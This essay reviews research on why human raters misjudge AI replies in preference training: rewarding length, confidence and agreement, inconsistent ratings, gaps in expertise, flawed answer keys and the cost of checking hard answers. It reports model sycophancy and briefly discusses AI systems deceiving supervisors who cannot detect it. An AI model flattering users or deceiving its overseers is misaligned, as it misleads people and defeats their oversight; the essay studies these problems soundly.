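People can even draw the wrong lesson from experience. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one. They concluded that praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary whatever the instructor says.

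### What people reward in AI answers

The three features of a language model's replies most suspected of biasing people's judgments are length, an assertive tone and agreement with the person asking.

The standard reference on tone is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. They had models write replies in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. People judged the assertive replies to be more factual than they were. This is a bias by any definition, because the judgments can be checked against the facts and they err in a consistent direction.

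Length is harder to classify. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings from late 2023, in which 1,396 people from many countries scored 29,347 replies by 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among replies to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the score of any feature measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length, a fairly typical difference between two such replies, was associated with 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points and lists and headings with 1.93 more, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer. These differences are modest compared with the 52-point range of scores within a typical conversation.

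Some of this is taste. In their written comments, at least 24 per cent of participants asked for longer or more detailed replies and at least 7 per cent for shorter ones, and those who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight. But participants also perceived longer replies as more "factual and informative". The density of names and numbers in a reply, a crude measure of how much information it contains, had almost no association with this perception. Nobody checked the replies for accuracy, so the longer ones may have been more informative. The Linda problem suggests another explanation, that added detail makes an account more convincing even though each detail is one more thing that could be wrong.

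The preference for length also varies between datasets. In the preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen replies averaged only about three words longer than rejected ones.

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in five AI assistants and looked for its source in human preference data. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written reply that endorsed a misconception over a correct one.

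Users are often right, though, so a count of agreeing replies includes accurate replies as well as flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to grade both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, in three datasets of human choices. The choices in HH-RLHF were made by crowdworkers who imagined that they had written the requests, those in Chatbot Arena by real users, and those in Community Alignment by people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more than its rival, minus the share in which it agreed less.

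| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that both replies agreed equally. Much of the preference for agreement also appears where the user was right, which weakens the common explanation that raters simply reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users voted on replies in their own conversations and favoured the agreeing reply most strongly when they had made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relationships. Raters who judge other people's conversations have less reason to defend the user's view, so the size of this bias probably depends a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions they are given. Whether training strengthens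 the bias depends on how closely agreement correlates with the learned reward in the model's own replies.

### The state of the rater

A person's judgment may also change from hour to hour. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a rater scored the same or nearly the same thing twice. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues used, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these cases. One person scored an exchange of greetings ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

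In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When requests were reworded without changing their meaning, 17 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technical version of the same request. This resembles the disease problem, except that nobody chose the wording to push raters in a particular direction.

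Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency biases ratings in one direction, although it looks like random error. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Part of this effect may be an artefact of the scale, because a rater who gives every request 100 can never be inconsistent, and careless ratings of a very harmful request can only err downwards. Either way, a developer who averages all the ratings gets a lower figure than the more consistent raters alone would give.

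Fatigue is a plausible source of error in human judgments, but the evidence is thin. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Runs of five or more became most common in the batches where agreement between the annotators fell fastest. By contrast, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports little drift in two annotators who marked text from research papers as annoying or not. On items repeated without their knowledge, one gave the same label 61 times out of 80 and the other 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches done on different days but stayed flat within each.

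*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that people who work for the same contractor under the same conditions may shift together. A shared shift would be worse than the random error that tiredness would add if it only made people careless. This is a hypothesis, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day.

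### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that experiments like these make people look more foolish than they are, partly because of how the questions are worded. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that "probable" has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible". An experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably wants people to use the description, which would be irrelevant if "probable" had its mathematical meaning.

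In one study, 18 students in Munich answered the Linda problem and then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Fifteen committed the conjunction fallacy, judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase of the word. Far fewer people make this error when asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had found this effect themselves. Researchers dispute whether frequencies make the logic easier to see or just make the question clearer.

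The objection is strong against the Linda problem but much weaker against the other examples. The question about African countries asked for a percentage, and the disease problem was already about numbers of people, though a critic could reply that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open. People also sometimes violate the conjunction rule when asked for frequencies. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, one group estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and another estimated how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. People might have noticed the mistake if they had seen both questions.

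Hertwig and Gigerenzer's point about meaning matters for ratings of AI output. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who picks the kinder of two replies may have correctly judged which one is more helpful in their sense of the word. That choice would not be irrational, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted the accurate reply, because the reward model learns from the choice without any information about how the rater interpreted the question.

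Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules work well in the environments where people use them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of a group in Chicago answered correctly, compared with everyone in a group in Munich, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Picking the city one recognises is a good rule because large cities get mentioned more often.

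People may have learned to trust length and confidence because someone who writes a long, detailed answer usually has to know something, and someone who bluffs risks their reputation. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that non-experts can judge experts partly by their tone, confidence and crispness. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models.

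The old signals, such as length and confidence, may not carry over to language models, because a model can write a long, assured reply about as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, and training makes whatever raters reward more common. Suppose half of a model's replies are right, and 70 per cent of the right ones are long but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones are. A long reply is then right 70 per cent of the time, so trusting length is a sensible rule for a rater. If training on such ratings then makes 95 per cent of the right replies and 90 per cent of the wrong ones long, a long reply is right only 51 per cent of the time, and the rule is barely better than a coin toss.

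These figures are invented. Real training may also make more replies right, and raters may learn that fluent replies can be wrong. But training on ratings changes a model in response to the rule its raters use, whereas San Antonio's fame did not depend on how people compared it with San Diego. To keep working, a rule would need a cue that is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one, such as a calculation the rater can repeat. Repeating it takes slow thinking, which a quick rating leaves out.

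## Questions beyond the judge's expertise

Slow thinking helps only people who know enough about a question to reason about it. Suppose someone sends an AI system a photograph of a crack in a concrete beam, and the system produces two replies. One says the crack is harmless shrinkage, and the other warns that the beam could fail suddenly. A structural engineer could probably tell which is right from the crack's position and angle. A rater without that training could study both replies for an hour, without any bias, and still have little reason to prefer one.

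### Who has the missing knowledge

In the beam example, the developer has asked the wrong person. An engineer knows the answer, so the developer can fix the problem by paying one. Until then, the data contain no sign of the problem.

Hiring expert judges is harder when several specialists each hold part of the knowledge. Whether a city should close a cracked bridge depends on how strong the bridge is, how long ambulances would take by another route, and who would be liable for an accident. Suppose a reply recommends keeping the bridge open, and its only flaw is that it overestimates the load the bridge can carry. An engineer rejects it, but an ambulance planner and a lawyer approve it because they see no errors in the parts they understand. The reply wins a majority vote by two to one, despite the only informed objection. The developer could let each specialist veto replies on their own subject,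 but the specialists may still miss a mistake that no single subject covers. For example, the engineer may have assumed that lorries will stay off the bridge, while the planner assumed that they will keep using it.

Sometimes even experts don't know the answer. For example, no engineer can say how a newly invented concrete will hold up after a hundred years. Experts can rule out forecasts that contradict the chemistry, but they cannot tell which of the remaining forecasts is right. Their ratings then show only which forecast seems more plausible, and the developer has no known correct answer to check the raters against.

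### Specialists and skilled outsiders

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, gives some idea of how much specialist knowledge helps. It tested specialists in the relevant field and skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. According to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, the specialists answered about 65 per cent correctly. The outsiders answered 34 per cent correctly, only 9 points more than they would get by guessing among four options. GPQA was designed to have questions that a web search could not answer, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than it would be for everyday questions.

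AI models have since overtaken both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page updated in September 2026 for a selection of the questions, lists a top score of 95.45 per cent. The company no longer runs the test on new models because scores are close to the maximum. On questions like these, the AI system may now have knowledge that the people judging its answers lack. A rater could use an AI assistant for help, but would then have to decide when to believe it.

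### Goldman's novice

Plato had Socrates wonder whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, poses a modern version in which a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but has no opinion on the subject that they trust enough to settle the disagreement.

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check it and esoteric if they cannot. The statement that the crack in the photograph runs diagonally is exoteric, while the statement that a diagonal crack near a support can mean the beam is about to fail is esoteric. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's.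 Goldman lists five sources of such grounds, which are not equally useful when both experts are fluent AI systems.

One source of evidence is how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the novice can take this as a sign that the first knows more, even without being able to check the rebuttals. Goldman considers a quick and smooth delivery a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have one too. Fluency is almost useless for comparing two language models, because both are fluent about everything. An unanswered objection is better evidence, but a model can nearly always produce some answer, and judging whether that answer is good usually takes expertise the novice lacks.

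The novice can also count how many other experts agree. Goldman shows with a short calculation when this helps. Let H be the claim that the beam is unsafe, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The weight of their agreement as evidence is a ratio of two probabilities, which splits into two factors:

P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) / P(X and Y believe H, if H is false)

= [P(X believes H, if true) / P(X believes H, if false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does, if true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does, if false)]

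Suppose each expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the novice starts out undecided. X's opinion multiplies the odds of H by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes H 80 per cent likely. If Y judged independently, the second factor is also 4, and the probability rises to 94 per cent. If Y merely repeats X, the second factor is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent, however many others do the same. It also stays at 80 per cent if Y agrees with X only some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

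Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, followers who chose their leader carefully might add some evidence through that choice. But it is hard to see how this would make agreement between two copies of one model count as additional evidence. Models from different companies are less alike, but they are trained on overlapping text and can share mistakes.

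*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports many such mistakes. It selected questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer, but not the gold answer. An AI model with access to authoritative sources then found the gold answer wrong in 23.8 per cent of these questions and right in 65.4 per cent, so the models had usually agreed on an error. These figures do not measure how reliable agreement between models is overall, because the audit excluded every question on which the majority matched the gold answer.

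A judge who can't evaluate an answer can also look at credentials, since a degree is awarded by people who were able to judge its holder's work. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score. Scores can separate a strong system from a weak one, but they help less in choosing among the best, since the top three on GPQA Diamond are within one percentage point of one another. Scores are also less reliable when the benchmark's answer key contains errors.

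An expert's interests matter as well. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Training an AI system on ratings can distort its advice in a similar way, because it favours replies that please people. If developers trained both systems like this, the novice has reason to trust each of them less but no reason to prefer one. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

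Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, or checkable by novices. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. A novice who sees someone get such predictions right repeatedly can infer that the person has expertise. Of the five sources, this one works best for AI systems, because they can answer thousands of questions whose answers later become known. However, companies replace their models every few months, and a good record on eclipses would be little evidence that a model's predictions about concrete in a hundred years are right.

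Raters in RLHF usually cannot use the source's credentials, interests or track record to choose between two replies, because both often come from the same model. They can only go by the arguments, which novices are worst at judging.

### When specialists do the rating

Developers can avoid the novice's problem by paying specialists to rate replies in their own field, but specialists' preferences may still not measure what the developer wants to know. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians, who compared language models' replies to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each reply. The clinicians also scored replies from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so each choice can be compared with the same clinician's view of how safe the two replies were.

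In 5,168 comparisons with the necessary scores, the preferred reply scored no higher than the other reply for harmlessness in 46 per cent of cases and for accuracy in 39 per cent. In about a fifth, it scored no higher on any of the safety criteria.

These figures are less alarming than the paper's title. The preferred reply scored lower for harmlessness in only 4 per cent of comparisons, and lower for accuracy in about 2 per cent. The other 42 per cent in the harmlessness figure were ties, and a clinician who thinks two replies are equally safe can reasonably pick the clearer one.

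Elhassan and colleagues also examined which features best predict the choices. Length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, scoring 0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1. They call the first group surface features. That label seems wrong for completeness, since a reply that omits a warning sign could injure a patient. Their ranking of models is harder to interpret. The most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18 per cent of ratings, compared with only 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, but clinicians tested the models on different cases. These results suggest that a reward model trained on the choices would learn a great deal about presentation as well as safety. A developer who mainly wants safety would do better to ask clinicians about it directly.

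Specialists also take a long time to grade answers, and they often disagree. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business professionals grade long answers by six models to 413 management problems. Grading the six answers to a single problem took about five hours. Two professionals graded each set independently, and the Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.34 for overall preference. If there are no ties, this means they put a pair of answers in the same order about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.43 when they used a checklist written by the problem's author. Some of the disagreement may come from real differences in business judgment, which more expertise would not remove.

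### Errors in experts' answer keys

Experts write many of the gold answers that developers use to test models and raters, and these answers can be wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, describes how the organisers built it. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went on to human review only if leading models had failed it. It then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, followed by a second round of approval.

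Filtering out the questions that models could answer made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 that have wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent before any reviewer sees the questions.

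Reviewers did not catch all the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse compared the answers with published literature and judged about 29 per cent of those in biology and chemistry to be wrong or misleading. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers did not require them to check the answer in full.

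In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with help from specialists and AI models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score rose from 14 to 52 per cent on text-only questions where the wording or the answer changed. Part of this rise comes from the method, because Zhai and colleagues found suspect questions by looking for disagreement between models and the answer key, and models also suggested corrections.

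One of their corrections shows how much a gold answer can depend on how the question is interpreted. Some systems speed up text generation by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was how often the target accepts if the same model is both draft and target. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because chips perform the two calculations a little differently. The corrected answer is 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who runs such systems could defend the original.

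To judge the 689 uncertain questions, the reviewers would have needed outside references, knowledge they lacked, or the resolution of a dispute among experts. If an answer key is wrong, training a model on it penalises correct answers.

### Experience that does not teach

Years of work in a field do not always make someone's judgment reliable. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the psychological research on this for Forum AI, a company that turns expert judgment into automated evaluation. The best-known negative result comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 work on political experts, whose judgment tended to become unreliable when they made long-range predictions. In 2015, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described "superforecasters", who used structured methods, regularly checked their accuracy, and did significantly better than experts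 relying on unaided judgment.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice in it with feedback. Chess meets both conditions, since the rules never change and every game has a result. Long-range political forecasting falls short on both, because by the time forecasters learn whether they were right, the governments and alliances they studied may have changed.

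Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that important tasks in medicine, intelligence analysis, law and finance may meet the conditions. Whether they do depends more on the task than on the profession. A radiologist who sees the biopsy results gets clear feedback, but an analyst whose warning leads a government to act may never learn whether the threat was real.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi is more sceptical, arguing in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same biases as novices and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. The point about bias fits the experiments in which the order of moral cases swayed philosophers too. But the specialists' lead over outsiders on GPQA shows that the argument does not extend to questions with settled answers, where experts have textbooks, experiments and colleagues to correct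 them.

Some questions about AI meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An engineer who predicts that a change to the code will speed up training can find out within days and make many such predictions in a year. It is much harder to become good at predicting whether a training method will keep a system honest once the system is more capable than its supervisors. Developers change their systems so quickly that a pattern in one generation may not hold in the next. Feedback can also mislead, because supervisors who are successfully deceived see what they would have seen if the system had been honest, and so become more confident in a prediction that was wrong. If the failure is a catastrophe, the feedback comes too late for anyone to learn from it.

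The two conditions apply to intuition, but AI researchers also have other methods. For example, they can build a system that deceives people and test whether supervisors notice. This provides some of the missing feedback, although someone still has to judge how closely the test system resembles a future one. A rater with a few minutes to compare two replies on the subject cannot run an experiment and has to rely on intuition.

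### Judging papers that AI helped to write

AI has made it much harder for specialists to judge work in theoretical computer science, even though a proof is either right or wrong and they can usually tell which if they have enough time. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, are becoming more common.

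In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee of STOC 2027, one of those conferences, wrote that AI tools have made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, their area or the reasons for studying them. It therefore limits each author to five papers, submitted publicly under their own name. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness, but not to replace their own judgment. This help is worth less if the model that checks a proof is closely related to the one that wrote it, for the same reason that a follower's agreement adds little to the leader's opinion.

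Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that reflects their own understanding of the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The talk is a cue of the kind Goldman describes, because a reviewer infers from the performance whether the speaker knows the subject. This suits one of the committee's aims, a conference where speakers can answer questions about their results. But the talk could mislead reviewers about the proof, since an author may explain a flawed proof well or fail to explain a correct one. If someone has written a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check it without such cues, but it can't check whether the theorem matters.

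The committee also worried about the number of submissions. The conference drew about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules in place, the public list from STOC shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to judge, before any help from outside reviewers.

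## Questions that take too much computation

A reviewer may know every definition in a proof, have no stake in the result and still misjudge the proof because they haven't worked out what follows from the definitions. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made this difference between knowing facts and working out their consequences central to the study of decisions. Economists usually imagined a person who finds the best available option. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". He later called this idea bounded rationality, and his *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines it by limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. An expert or a good library can help with limited knowledge, but limited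 computational capacity remains a problem even for someone who has all the relevant facts.

### Knowing the facts without their consequences

Most formal theories of judgment assume logical omniscience, the idea that a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Real people fall far short of this. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

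The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the assumption could even lead to bad advice. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so the person must compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

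Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. The same people would probably struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson explains that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Most adults have such a method for multiplying but not for factoring. A rater may therefore be able to judge a reply that states the factors, but not one that merely asserts that 1591 is not prime.

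### Finding an answer and checking one

A person can factor 1591 by hand by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until they reach the twelfth prime number, 37, which divides it evenly. Checking the result takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as numbers get longer. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, whereas the fastest factoring method Aaronson describes for ordinary computers needs roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Much of the internet's encryption has relied on this difference.

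Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, sorts problems into classes. Three of them matter here.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. "Does this number have a factor below 1,000?" is one, because the factor itself is the evidence.
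- PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a suitable limit on its length, where a strategy has to answer every possible reply to every move.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Almost all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson suggests that if they were the same, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

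RLHF rests on the hope that people can judge answers they could not have written. That hope is reasonable for problems in NP, as long as the answer comes with evidence short enough to read. But many of the claims people want from an AI system are harder to check. Suppose a city could build any combination of 50 possible tram links. If an assistant claims that a certain network costs less than 500 million euros, it can list the links and their prices, and anyone can add them up. If it claims that this is the *best* network for the money, a rater would have to rule out all the others. A planner who assessed one combination per second would need 12 days if there were only 20 possible links, but about 36 million years for 50, because 50 links allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion.

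Showing that something has no flaw can take far more computation than showing that it has one. A programmer who finds an input that crashes a program can prove the flaw by running the program once on that input. Someone who claims that no such input exists has to account for every possible input, and a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ of them.

Sometimes a clever argument covers all the cases at once. Aaronson's example is that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Certain kinds of computer search would try arrangements almost endlessly, while a person can prove it in one line by counting the pigeons and the holes. Programmers can likewise prove some programs correct. But nobody knows a general way to produce short proofs of such claims, and a rater can't assume that a short proof exists for the plan or program under review.

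### What the classes show about human judges

These classes describe how the required effort grows with the size of a problem, usually in the worst case, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular person can judge a particular answer. For example, a tram problem is trivial if only one link fits the budget, even though the general problem may be among the hardest in NP.

A problem can also be easy in theory but impractical for an unaided person. Multiplication is quick by the standards of complexity theory, but multiplying two 300-digit numbers by hand takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or 25 hours at one per second. Aaronson doubts that unaided people can efficiently solve every problem in P, the class of problems that complexity theory treats as easy.

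If P and NP differ, no method can solve every case of the hardest NP problems in a time that stays manageable as the cases grow. Giving raters more hours or a faster computer would then only let them handle somewhat larger cases. People and AI systems both face this limit, since the problems that theorists call intractable for computers seem to be at least as hard for people. An assistant that claims to have found the best tram network may therefore be wrong without anyone in the conversation being able to tell.

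Even when each step is easy, there may be too many for a person to check without error. Suppose a reviewer judges each step of a proof correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that one slip makes another no more or less likely. The chance of judging 1,000 steps without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. The reviewer will make ten slips on average. To have an even chance of making none, they would need an error rate of about one in 1,440 steps.

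Independent slips are easy to repair. If the reviewer reads every step twice, and a third time whenever the first two verdicts differ, the chance of ending with 1,000 correct verdicts rises to 74 per cent, for about twice the work. But real slips are unlikely to be independent. A false step that looks obvious on the first reading will probably look obvious on the second, and a reviewer who has misunderstood a definition may misjudge every step that uses it. Such clustering makes a perfect run more likely than 4 in 100,000, but rereading corrects few of these repeated errors. Reading every step also takes a lot of human time, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies methods in which the judge checks only a disputed step.

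### Experiments with every fact on the screen

The knapsack problem is similar to the tram problem but smaller. Given each item's value and weight, the solver must choose which items to pack to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each. The screen showed every value and weight and kept a running total, so participants had all the facts they needed and hardly had to add.

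People asked to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack found it in only 37.4 per cent of attempts. One problem had just ten items, so a computer could solve it in a fraction of a second by trying all 1,024 combinations. Yet the sets people chose were worth 97.4 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3 per cent for a knapsack filled at random. That is good enough for many purposes, but such choices would be a poor guide to whether an answer is optimal. They would be an even worse guide in a task where a near miss is worthless, such as finding the one flaw that lets an intruder into a computer system.

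Participants who had found the best set did not always recognise it. Among those who solved a problem on the first attempt, 31.2 per cent failed to solve it on the second, although someone certain of having the best set would have had every reason to choose it again. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that people mostly did not know they had succeeded. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because more than two thirds repeated their success.

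Comparing two finished knapsacks, however, would have been effortless, because the screen showed their totals. A rater comparing two replies doesn't need to know whether either is the best possible, but this helps only when the quality of each reply is easy to see. A rater comparing just two tram networks would have to trace thousands of journeys through each to work out how many minutes it would save passengers.

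Participants had four minutes per attempt and nearly always submitted before the limit, after 172 seconds on average. Those who took longer packed somewhat more valuable sets but were no more likely to find the best one. Participants also rarely removed items they had packed early, so a poor start tended to persist.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, compared three kinds of yes-or-no problem. In one, people could set five variables to true or false, and each of several light bulbs lit up if at least one of its three conditions held. They had to decide whether any setting would light every bulb. There were only 32 settings and people had up to 110 seconds, but they answered 13 per cent of the problems wrongly. They were wrong 15 per cent of the time on a route-planning problem with 20 cities, and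 17 per cent of the time on a knapsack problem with six items.

The researchers had chosen the limits for the bulb and route tasks to produce roughly this accuracy, so the averages are weak evidence of people's ability. The differences between problems are more informative. The answer is nearly always yes for problems with very few constraints and nearly always no for problems with very many. The problems in between are the hardest for computers. People found them hardest too, taking longer on them in the bulb and route tasks and still making more mistakes. A rater may likewise find it easy to dismiss a plan that costs five times the budget, but very hard to judge one that might just fit.

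Neither experiment shows that extra time is useless, because difficult problems cause both long deliberation and errors. Researchers have to vary time pressure themselves to find out what it does.

### When a bias saves effort

Time pressure can turn a limit on computation into a bias. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, study the mind as a system that has to spend limited resources well. For a given situation, they define the best mental shortcut as the one, among those a brain can carry out, with the highest value of

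expected benefit of the resulting judgment − expected cost of the time and effort it takes

One such shortcut is satisficing, Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second if all its payoffs are above $5, without looking at the other five. A rater does something similar when they approve a reply after finding no obvious mistake in it.

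Anchoring, the tendency to start from some value and adjust it too little, can also come from saving mental effort. Suppose a person's first guess is 16 minutes too low, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. They lose one point for each minute of error and 1.5 points for each round. Their total loss is 7 points if they stop after two rounds, 6.5 after three and 7 after four, so it is best to stop after three, with the estimate still 2 minutes too low. If they lose 3 points for each round, it is best to stop after two, with the estimate 4 minutes too low. The person manages their effort as well as possible, but every estimate they reach this way is biased towards their first guess. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, reach the same conclusion with a more realistic model, in which the mind moves through possible answers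 at random and stops while its answer still depends on where it began.

This account implies that people should anchor more when they are penalised for taking time. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking people to predict when a commuter would get on a bus. Participants saw the timetable, the time the commuter reached the stop and ten earlier departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second of thought, and in some rounds they also lost points for errors. On average, the time penalty reduced people's adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 per cent of the distance between their apparent starting guess and the bus's actual departure time.

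Half of those rounds had no penalty for errors, so it made sense to click at once when delay was penalised. Raters who want to be right are more like the participants who lost points for errors. Their adjustment fell from 57.8 to 42.5 per cent when delay was penalised too. In a second experiment, where people first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a suggested time, the corresponding fall was from 44.4 to 32.0 per cent.

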